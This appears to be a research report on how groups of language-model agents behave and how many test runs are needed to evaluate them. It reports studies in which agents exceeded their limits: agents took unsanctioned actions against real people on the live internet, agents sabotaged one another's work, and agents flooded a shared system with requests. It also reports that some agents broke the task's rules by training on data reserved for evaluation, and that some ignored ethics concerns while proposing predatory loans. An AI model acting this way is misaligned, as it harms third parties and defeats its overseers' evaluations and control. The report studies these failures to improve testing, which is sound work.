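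Groups of all four models (three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) nevertheless eventually agreed on a single letter. All but the oldest, Llama 2, did so within 15 rounds, where a round has as many pairings as the group has agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

Whether a group agrees on a letter is a separate question from whether it favours a particular one. Groups that could choose from the whole alphabet settled on A, but this preference didn't emerge from interaction, because single agents already preferred A on their first move. The researchers therefore also ran groups with only two letters, Q and M, because the models had no clear initial preference between them. The table shows how often an agent with an empty memory chose M, how many of 40 groups settled on M, and how many stubborn agents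 it took to overturn an existing agreement.

| Model | First choices of M | Groups that settled on M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

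Individual Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q on their first move, yet every group settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The evidence for it is very strong in the three Llama models but weak in Claude. Claude groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Claude groups were also equally easy to overturn in both directions, as expected if they had no bias.

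The stubborn agents always played the other letter, whatever their partners did. The share needed to convert a group ranged from one agent in 48 (2%) to a two-thirds majority. A Llama 3.1 group that began in full agreement on Q switched to M without any stubborn agents. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, but here the threshold depends on the model and on which letter the group already uses, so there is no reason to expect a single number for language models. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs each, with agents that remembered three encounters instead of five.

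### One agent's replies contain the bias

Individual agents showed no preference when their memories were empty, and only in that sense did they lack the collective bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues also recorded a single Llama 3.1 agent's responses to short histories, and those responses show the preference.

After one encounter, the agent behaves almost symmetrically. It repeats its letter after a match in over 99% of cases and takes its partner's letter after a mismatch in about 97%. After two encounters, it chooses M 56% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. Almost four fifths of this tilt towards M comes from one pair of histories in which both encounters were mismatches. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next in 84.8% of cases. An agent with the mirror-image history chooses Q in only 45.1%, though the two rates would be equal if the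 model treated the letters alike.

In the later study of group size by Flint and colleagues, simulations from stored replies closely matched groups of live models, which confirms that replies of this kind are enough to reproduce the group's behaviour. So the bias is already present in an individual model's replies. The group produces the histories in which the model is biased and feeds the result back until everyone agrees. Similarly, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measurements of single choices predicted which groups could get stuck on an opinion their members disfavour.

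Flint and colleagues found that interaction in groups of 24 agents could strengthen a first preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents choosing between "her" and "his" settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference at the start. Llama agents alone preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups of six or more reversed this preference. An engineer who finds that a model has no first preference between two job applicants' names could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that a group will be neutral.

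### Did the models already know the game?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the original experiment can't show that agents organise themselves. Data leakage means that the test, or its answer, was in the model's training data. Social scientists have written about coordination games for decades, so an agent may recognise one and settle on a convention because it learned in training that players are supposed to.

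To find out whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed the prompt to 14 models ten times each and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that replacing the words with odd symbols would not prevent recognition, because models could still identify the game from its structure.

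They also object that the simulation narrows an agent's options to the last matched word, which makes later matches on that word trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends this rule as a standard part of the naming game. The original researchers' data are a better defence, because a single agent that had just matched on M still chose Q in 1% of cases, and a whole Llama 3.1 group abandoned Q for M without outside pressure. Neither could have happened if the program had left the agents only one letter.

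The reply's case is stronger on data leakage. The researchers asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer from every model was "one player". A model that acted on that answer and stuck to its first successful letter would prevent the population from agreeing on one letter, because different pairs succeed with different letters.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose every agent repeats its letter after a match and takes its partner's letter after a mismatch, which is nearly what the recorded agent did after one encounter. When an agent holding Q meets one holding M, they swap letters, so the number of agents holding each letter stays the same and the group never agrees. The numbers also stay the same if agents keep their letters after a mismatch. Knowing the textbook advice to repeat what worked therefore can't produce the agreement,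 which must come from how agents respond to longer histories and from occasional exceptions.

The reply also cites results that the leakage account does not explain. Nothing in the literature on coordination games predicts that M should beat Q, and a model reproducing the expected outcome would keep an established convention rather than switch when a few agents persistently use a different one.

A less specific kind of leakage is still possible, because the models' training data contains a great deal of writing about people conforming to those around them. This may have shaped how the models respond to a run of failures. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen, but admit that this is difficult and that only control over the training data would fully settle the question.

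The objection is serious for the claim that language models form conventions for the same reasons as people, because a model that imitates descriptions of people would behave the same way. It doesn't weaken the claim that a group of these models will reach agreement without being told to, often on a word that the first choices don't predict. Someone who deploys such a group has to deal with that agreement whether or not the models are imitating people.

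### A recording works as well as a live partner

Li and colleagues directly compared receiving messages with interacting in a live group. They ran their two copies of GPT-2 for 200 rounds, using the same ten seeds for each arrangement. At a temperature of 0.01, incoming messages raised the share of one category of output from about 4% to about 25%. When both agents received each other's messages, that category became common in both agents' outputs.

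The researchers call the category D. They define it in their code and give the definition in a supplement, not in the main text. The remaining rounds are either failed attempts at a reply or other text. The researchers compare shares of D between agents and don't interpret the absolute values. D is evidence that the kind of output changed, but the main text doesn't show whether the change was for better or worse. Strictly correct answers did not rise by a comparable amount.

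They then replaced the live sender with messages recorded from a third copy of the model in a separate run. The share of D was 22.1 percentage points higher in the receiver than in the sender, compared with 20.7 points for live messages, and the margins of error overlap. Giving an agent more of its own earlier messages raised the share by only 2.9 points.

The recording had the same effect on the receiving agent as a live exchange, even though a recording can't respond. The change in the receiver therefore requires only text from another source, not a conversation or a second agent running at the same time. *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* is true as a title only if "isolation" means receiving no messages, since an agent by itself with a suitable text file would behave in the same way.

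Part of the rise also comes from a difference in failure rates. At this temperature, the sender's rate of failing to produce a usable reply was about 60 percentage points higher than the receiver's, so the receiver had more chances to produce D. If the receiver never failed, D would make up 25% of its successful rounds and roughly 10% of the sender's, an increase of 2.5 times instead of six. Any failures by the receiver would make the ratio smaller still. Li and colleagues report that the main gap persists when they leave out the failed rounds, so the difference in failure rates is probably not the whole explanation.

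The failures also show that GPT-2 is very different from current models. It has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the small Qwen2.5-7B in the committee experiments, and was not trained to follow instructions. Each message had at most 35 new tokens. Li and colleagues defend the choice of GPT-2 by noting that lightweight models run on phones and other small devices, and that a model without safety training shows its basic behaviour more clearly. Experiments with GPT-2 can show that incoming text can push a model into output it rarely produces alone, but the size of the effect and the kind of output could be entirely different in a model trained for conversation.

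### A statistical test for coordination

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tests whether a group contains information that its members lack, rather than looking for one particular pattern. Suppose two agents each guess 0 or 1 at random and succeed if their guesses add up to 1. Knowing one guess doesn't help predict whether they succeeded, because the odds are even either way, but knowing both shows whether they did. Researchers call this kind of information synergy. If the two agents always made the same guess, either guess would reveal the other, and the information would be redundant.

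Riedl's groups play a larger version of this game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to "too low" in the same way, they overshoot and then all come down together, so they need to behave differently from one another.

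One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group predicts its own next result with how well its members do:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess in that round, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. $S$ is positive when the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. If several agents' guesses carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, so $S$ can be negative even when there is some synergy.

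Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents at a temperature of 1 and compared each group's data with shuffled versions of the same data. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than a well-calibrated test should produce by chance. The combined result across all 600 groups was highly significant ($p < 10^{-16}$), and a second version of the measure was above zero under all three sets of instructions.

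These results can both be right if many groups have a synergy that is too slight to detect in a single game but detectable over hundreds of games combined. In that case, the test supports a claim about GPT-4.1 groups in general, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether one particular group of ten is coordinating.

Some synergy could also come from the game itself. The program adds up the guesses and gives everyone feedback on the total, so the total would help predict the next total even if every agent followed a fixed rule and ignored the others. Riedl checks the results against a baseline without synergy between agents and reports that they hold.

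Groups behaved differently depending on their instructions. Some agents got only the rules, some also got a persona with an occupation and personality, and the rest got the rules, a persona and advice to think about what other agents might do. Personas gave agents more stable individual habits. The combined behaviour of three agents predicted the group's next error better than chance only when agents also got the advice. Yet the three kinds of group succeeded about equally often, so the extra coordination brought no clear benefit. Groups with both more synergy and more redundancy did better ($p = 0.014$), but Riedl cautions that these properties develop alongside success and are hard to separate from it.

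Riedl describes the advice as moving groups from a "chaotic regime" into a deep basin of attraction. The experiment doesn't show that either existed, because the agents sampled their answers and nobody disturbed the groups to see whether they returned to their earlier behavior.

In an earlier round of 7,150 games, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. The likely reason is that sampling makes identical agents act differently from one another, while at temperature zero they tend to act in unison, like the Prisoner's Dilemma players who all switched sides at once.

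Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This general standard would make claims of emergence easier to compare, but researchers have proposed several formulas for separating synergy from redundancy, some of which rest on incompatible assumptions. The full calculation also becomes unmanageable with six or more agents, so Riedl's second test covers only pairs.

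The synergy standard also conflicts with how other researchers use the word "emergent." Flint Ashery and colleagues call the agreement in the naming game emergent because it arises from local encounters without central direction. But once all 24 agents say M, any one agent's answer predicts the others', so the information is redundant. The finished agreement would therefore not qualify as emergent under the synergy standard, although the process that led to it might.

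### How many simulated societies pass a stricter design?

Problems with prompts and training data are also common in simulations other than the naming game. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The shares it reports exclude studies that gave too little information to judge.

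| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to summary figures | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a lasting memory | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
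| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. In one study of how false news spreads, for example, the agents' prompt included an instruction to "demonstrate confirmation bias," so the convergence of their beliefs may reflect obedience to the prompt more than group behavior.

The 91.1% figure overstates the problem when the question is whether groups of AI agents behave differently from their members. The audit assesses whether simulations are evidence about human society, so it requires varied backgrounds and human data. A company that deploys ten identical agents doesn't need either to find out how they behave as a group. Minimal control and unawareness are the requirements that matter most here, because they address the simpler causes that a claim of emergence has to exclude.

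The auditors tested unawareness by giving six recent models the instructions from each study and asking them to infer its purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a pilot with older models. The auditors take this as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the rise may come from the choice of studies. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that recognising an experiment doesn't prove that a model acts on that knowledge.

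The auditors reproduced five experiments under stricter conditions and report that the published patterns often disappeared or reversed. Their examples include the decay of messages in the telephone game and the tendency of simulated social networks to become balanced, with friends of friends becoming friends. They object that telephone-game studies, including the one by Perez and colleagues, have agents only rephrase each message, whereas people would absorb it and retell it from memory. This objection is a good reason not to treat such chains as models of human gossip. But many working systems pass text from one agent to the next for rewriting, and drift that disappears when agents have lasting memory could still affect systems whose agents lack it.

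The models most often recognized classic games about cooperation and conflict, such as the donor game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, failing to identify the purpose in only 15.8% of cases. An agent that recognizes a Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate because its training text presents cooperation as the admirable choice, but behave differently when it negotiates a real contract that no textbook describes. Researchers could check this by giving agents an ordinary business task with the same payoffs and comparing how often they cooperate in each setting.

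## How many runs does a test need?

A few runs can reveal a large difference between two systems, but detecting a small difference can take dozens, and detecting a rare behaviour can take several hundred. Testing groups of interacting agents takes even more computation, because each group usually counts as a single observation.

### Sixty thousand attempts to repair software

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026) measured how much the scores of identical agents vary. It used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software bugs. An agent reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and automated tests check the repair.

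The study tested three models, each with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and run it in a loop. Each combination attempted all 500 tasks ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. The 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens.

Each agent ran ten times under identical conditions, and its best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. This gap tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. The table gives each agent's average score and standard deviation across its ten runs.

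| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
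| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) didn't reduce the standard deviation of any of the six agents' scores. The standard deviation was larger for four of them, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it, so those increases may be due to chance. Greedy decoding also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

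Setting the temperature to zero only delayed the first difference between runs. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent typically first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, with nearly all the work still ahead. In one task at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one wrote that it would "search for" code and the other that it would "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

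The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

### Solved once or solved every time

A score over 500 tasks varies much less than the result on any one task, because good and bad luck on different tasks mostly cancel out. Two other measures describe what happens when an agent repeats the same task. **Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent solved a task in $c$ of $m$ attempts, the estimates for that task are

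$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ attempts. Suppose an agent solved a task in seven of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of them, and 21 contain only successes, so pass^5 is about 8%. Every choice of five contains at least one success, because there were only three failures, so pass@5 is 100%. The benchmark figure is the average over all tasks.

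DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on one try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% on all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, it would solve about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Five tries would still produce both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks.

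Pass@5 is only useful to someone who can tell which of the five attempts worked. Automated tests can often identify a working software repair. There is no such test for a committee's advice on health insurance, so a user who gets five different recommendations is no better off than a user who gets one.

### Do faulty tasks undermine the finding?

In the same month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For example, one task's tests require a specific function name that the description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and their solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, now labels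 the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

These faults make the scores a poor measure of programming ability, but they don't undermine the finding that identical runs get different scores. Agents always fail a task whose tests reject every reasonable fix, and nearly always pass one whose solution the model has memorised, so neither kind of task adds much spread. Some faulty tests could add spread, if an agent passes only when it happens to guess the required name. The standard deviations might therefore rise or fall on a corrected benchmark.

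A coding task gave a similar result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, then scored the program on a million flights the agents had never seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Among the runs in which the agents followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings.

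### Comparing two systems

The number of runs needed to tell two systems apart depends on the spread $\sigma$ between runs and the difference $\Delta$ that the tester wants to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each system needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the software experiment, a difference of two points takes nine runs of each agent and a difference of one point takes 36. Each of these runs covers all 500 tasks, so comparing two agents to within a point takes 36,000 attempts.

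In the flight experiment, telling two agents apart on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model by their three-run averages, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Three runs were much more useful for getting a good result than for choosing an agent, since keeping the best rule-abiding program of the three reliably improved on a single attempt.

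Groups that make one decision are harder to compare, because each run gives a single yes or no instead of an average over 500 tasks. If one committee design recommends option A in 50% of runs and another in 60%, detecting that difference with the same certainty takes about 385 runs of each design.

### What a clean test leaves open

Testers often want to know whether a system ever does something harmful, and so they run it several times and find nothing. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the probability of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. After 100 clean runs, setting this equal to 5% gives

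$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

After 100 clean runs, a failure rate of up to about 3% is still possible at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, 100 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. For more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

The same equation gives the number of runs needed to see a behaviour at least once with 95% probability. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, it is

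$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which rounds up to 299.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten clean runs don't rule out frequent misbehavior. A system that misbehaves in one run out of five would still pass a ten-run test about 11% of the time.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

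The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. At that rate, the probability that a ten-run test shows nothing is

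$$\left(1-\tfrac{10}{122}\right)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

so a tester who stopped after ten runs would have missed the behaviour about 43% of the time. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability would take 36 runs.

This calculation assumes that the runs are alike and independent, but these runs were neither. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 were affected, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models.

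| Model | Affected runs | Rate | Chance that ten runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 75% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | not known |

Most tests use a single model. If a tester picked one of the seven models with probability proportional to its number of runs and ran it ten times, the chance of seeing nothing would be about 61%, taking the rates in the table as exact. The pooled figure of 43% is therefore too optimistic for such a test. The clean runs from the other five models are also weak evidence about any one of them, because these models averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 28%.

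AISI also found that some later agents discovered and used what an earlier agent had left online, and it describes the cases as clustered into a few connected behaviours. The ten affected runs therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, and the true rate is less certain than a calculation assuming independence would suggest. If what one agent leaves behind makes later misconduct more likely, a test that starts each run in a clean environment could find a lower rate.

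None of these rates applies directly to ordinary use. The institute switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and allowed open internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately.

### Ten agents in one world are one observation

Suppose all ten agents in a simulated world turn to theft. The first theft may have provoked the other nine agents, so the tester has only one observation of theft spreading. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for counting such connected cases as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a million data packets from a single simulated network as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

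The naming game from the previous section shows how large the mistake can be. A tester who saw all 24 Claude agents in one group say M, and counted them as 24 independent observations, would conclude with 95% confidence that at least 88% of Claude agents end up saying M, but 14 of the 40 Claude groups settled on Q.

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that $n$ agents are worth:

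$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much more alike agents in the same run are than agents from different runs. If $\rho$ is zero, ten agents in one run count as ten independent observations. They count as 5.3 when $\rho$ is 0.1, 1.8 when it is 0.5, and one when it is 1. For an outcome the whole group shares, such as a vote or the survival of a town, $\rho$ is 1 by definition.

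For individual behaviour, the figure can be much lower. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), eight copies of a Qwen3 model spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Each agent answered a short, unrelated personality questionnaire before and after the discussion. Across the four main sets of runs, $\rho$ for the change in answers ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Even at 0.13, the eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones.

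Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, but their personality questionnaire data don't justify a rule as strict as one observation per group. Their main evidence is that the agents' answers changed more after conversation than without it, by about 0.9 points summed over five personality scales. This doesn't show that the agents' answers depend on one another, because each agent could have changed independently. Agents that wrote the same amount of text alone also showed about three quarters of the extra change, and the remaining difference could be chance.

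It is still the right rule for most tests, because nobody can measure $\rho$ from a single world. If all ten agents steal, the model may be prone to theft or this world may have had an unlucky start. Telling these apart requires running more worlds rather than adding agents to the same one. For the same reason, a single run is weak evidence of how a model's societies usually end.

The right unit of analysis also depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the run as the unit when researchers test how repeatable a model's output is, and the model when they compare models. A hundred worlds run on two models therefore provide many observations of those two models, but only two observations of language models in general.

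### What one observation costs

Each run of the budget experiment called the model 960 times. At that rate, 299 runs, enough to catch a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, would take about 287,000 calls, compared with 299 calls for a single agent that answers one question. At the price of the Claude runs in the donor game, 299 runs would cost about $3,050. A company about to deploy a system could afford that, but most published experiments have used far fewer runs. Kong and colleagues used three for each condition. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticised earlier studies for relying on single runs and ran one simulated internet forum 30 times with different seeds, which is unusual. Thirty runs would still miss a 1% behaviour about 74% of the time.

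Retesting the same runs takes fewer resources than adding new ones, but may help little. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied models that modify the software around them, and treated each complete series of changes, called a lineage, as one observation. Lineages varied so much that detecting an average gain of 3 points would take about 126 of them, compared with 14 for a gain of 10 points. With the study's 27 lineages, the smallest detectable gain was about 6.7 points. By the study's estimate, retesting those 27 an unlimited number of times would lower this only to about 5.9. If individual tests were twice as noisy as the study assumed, unlimited retesting would lower it to about 2.1, so the benefit of retesting depends on how much of the variation comes from the tests themselves.

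For a fixed budget, running many small groups of agents gives more observations than running a few large ones. But a smaller group may behave differently, as the naming game showed, so the test groups need to be at least as large as the ones people will actually use.

Starting many runs from one saved state avoids repeating the early rounds, but the runs then share the same early history and show only the variation that arises after the save. If an outcome depends on the first few messages, a hundred such runs may all end the same way and make the result look more reliable than it is.

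### When the average describes no run

Even with enough runs, an average success rate can be misleading. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three quarters of requests are for the harder task, its average success rate is 35%, which isn't the rate on either task.

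Groups can produce a more extreme version of this when their runs settle at opposite outcomes, as described earlier. Suppose a town of ten agents is run 20 times, and everyone survives in ten runs and dies in the other ten. The average is five survivors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 7.4, but no run ended within that interval. More runs would narrow the interval around five, but they wouldn't make five a better forecast for the next run.

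A small number of runs can also miss one of the two clusters, which makes the results look very consistent. The table gives the probability that every run lands in the same cluster.

| Share of runs in each cluster | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% and 20% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% and 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

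If outcomes split 80–20, a tester who does three runs has a better than even chance of seeing the same outcome every time. The standard deviation would then be close to zero, and a tester who used it to calculate the number of runs for the next experiment would plan far too few.

Sometimes the smaller cluster of runs matters most. In the flight experiment, ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Removing those ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the gap between the pairings' averages. Even for the pairing with the most violations, five in 52 runs, removing them lowers the average only from 0.7427 to 0.7379. A tester who looked only at averages would miss the violations, and one who kept the top-scoring run would probably keep one that broke the rules.

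Listing how each run ended avoids this problem. For the 20 towns, "ten survived intact and ten died out" is nearly as short as "five survivors on average", and it lets an operator see that the next town has about an even chance of dying out.

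## Why can tests of single agents miss what a group will do, and what helps?

A test of one agent shows how it responds to messages that a tester chose. In a group, most of the messages an agent receives come from other agents, so the group can fail even if every member has passed its own test. Tests of the whole group find more problems, but they can't cover every message the agents might write, so limits on what the agents can do are as important as the tests.

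### Twenty single tests and 1,024 line-ups

Suppose a company has five distinct roles to fill, such as planner, researcher, programmer, reviewer and manager, and can choose from four language models for each. Testing every model in every role takes 4 × 5 = 20 tests, but there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible line-ups, even with fixed prompts. Five agents also form ten pairs. If the designer can connect or separate each pair, every line-up has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible networks, for a total of about a million different systems.

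Running each line-up 299 times, enough to catch a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, would take about 306,000 runs. A company that deploys one line-up only has to test that one, but it has to test again whenever it replaces a model. Pairwise testing, a shortcut used in software testing, can try every pair of models in every pair of roles with 16 well-chosen line-ups. These could reveal a programmer model that misinterprets the output of one particular planner model, but they might miss a fault that occurs only when three particular models are combined.

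The system can also change when the company does nothing. Providers update their models, and a busier server can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that even rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively produces a different agent.

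### When every member does its job

Reid and colleagues give an invented example of a factory run by four agents. The forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books the trucks. The other three agents do what would score well on a test, but the company spends millions on materials it doesn't need.

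Instructions that would be harmless alone can lead agents into conflict when combined. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, with no information about the others. The combined instructions led them to sabotage one another's work. The outcome also depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

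Another of Anthropic's experiments divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts they all shared favoured the worse of two options, and each agent also held private facts that favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A test of each agent's judgement would have missed this, because the agents failed to pass on or use the decisive facts.

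Teams can also make choices that their members reject when working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 business and software tasks in which profit or performance conflicted with ethics. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics in all 12. When a bank asked how to earn more from consumer loans, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The single agent scored 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team scored 0.35.

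Shen and colleagues found that agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections, concentrated on their part and lost sight of the whole problem. When colleagues raised ethical concerns, some agents ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a newer model. It was also smaller with other companies' models, but those had lower ethics scores to begin with, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a group behaves ethically.

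The comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of dividing the work. A single agent that received only the request for financial projections might also ignore ethics. If so, testing each agent alone with the narrow instructions it will get in the team would reveal part of the problem, and would take far less compute than running the whole team.

### Groups that outgrow the test

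A large group of agents can behave badly even if a small test group of identical agents behaves well. Suppose an agent adopts a bad idea 5% of the time when it reads it in another agent's post, and every agent that adopts the idea posts it once for all the others to read. In a group of 11, each adopter convinces at most 0.5 other agents on average, so typically fewer than two agents end up with the idea, including the one that started it. In a group of 41, each early adopter convinces about two others, and the idea reaches most of the group in roughly three quarters of runs. Testing a single agent would give the same 5% in both cases, or 0% if the tester never showed it a bad idea.

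Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. As the teams grew, the share of proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most unresolved. Newer models completed most of their changes, but agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding one another's files.

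In another test, agents shared a system that could process a limited number of jobs. To get their own jobs accepted, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Checking often is sensible when an agent has the system to itself, so a test of a single agent could miss this problem.

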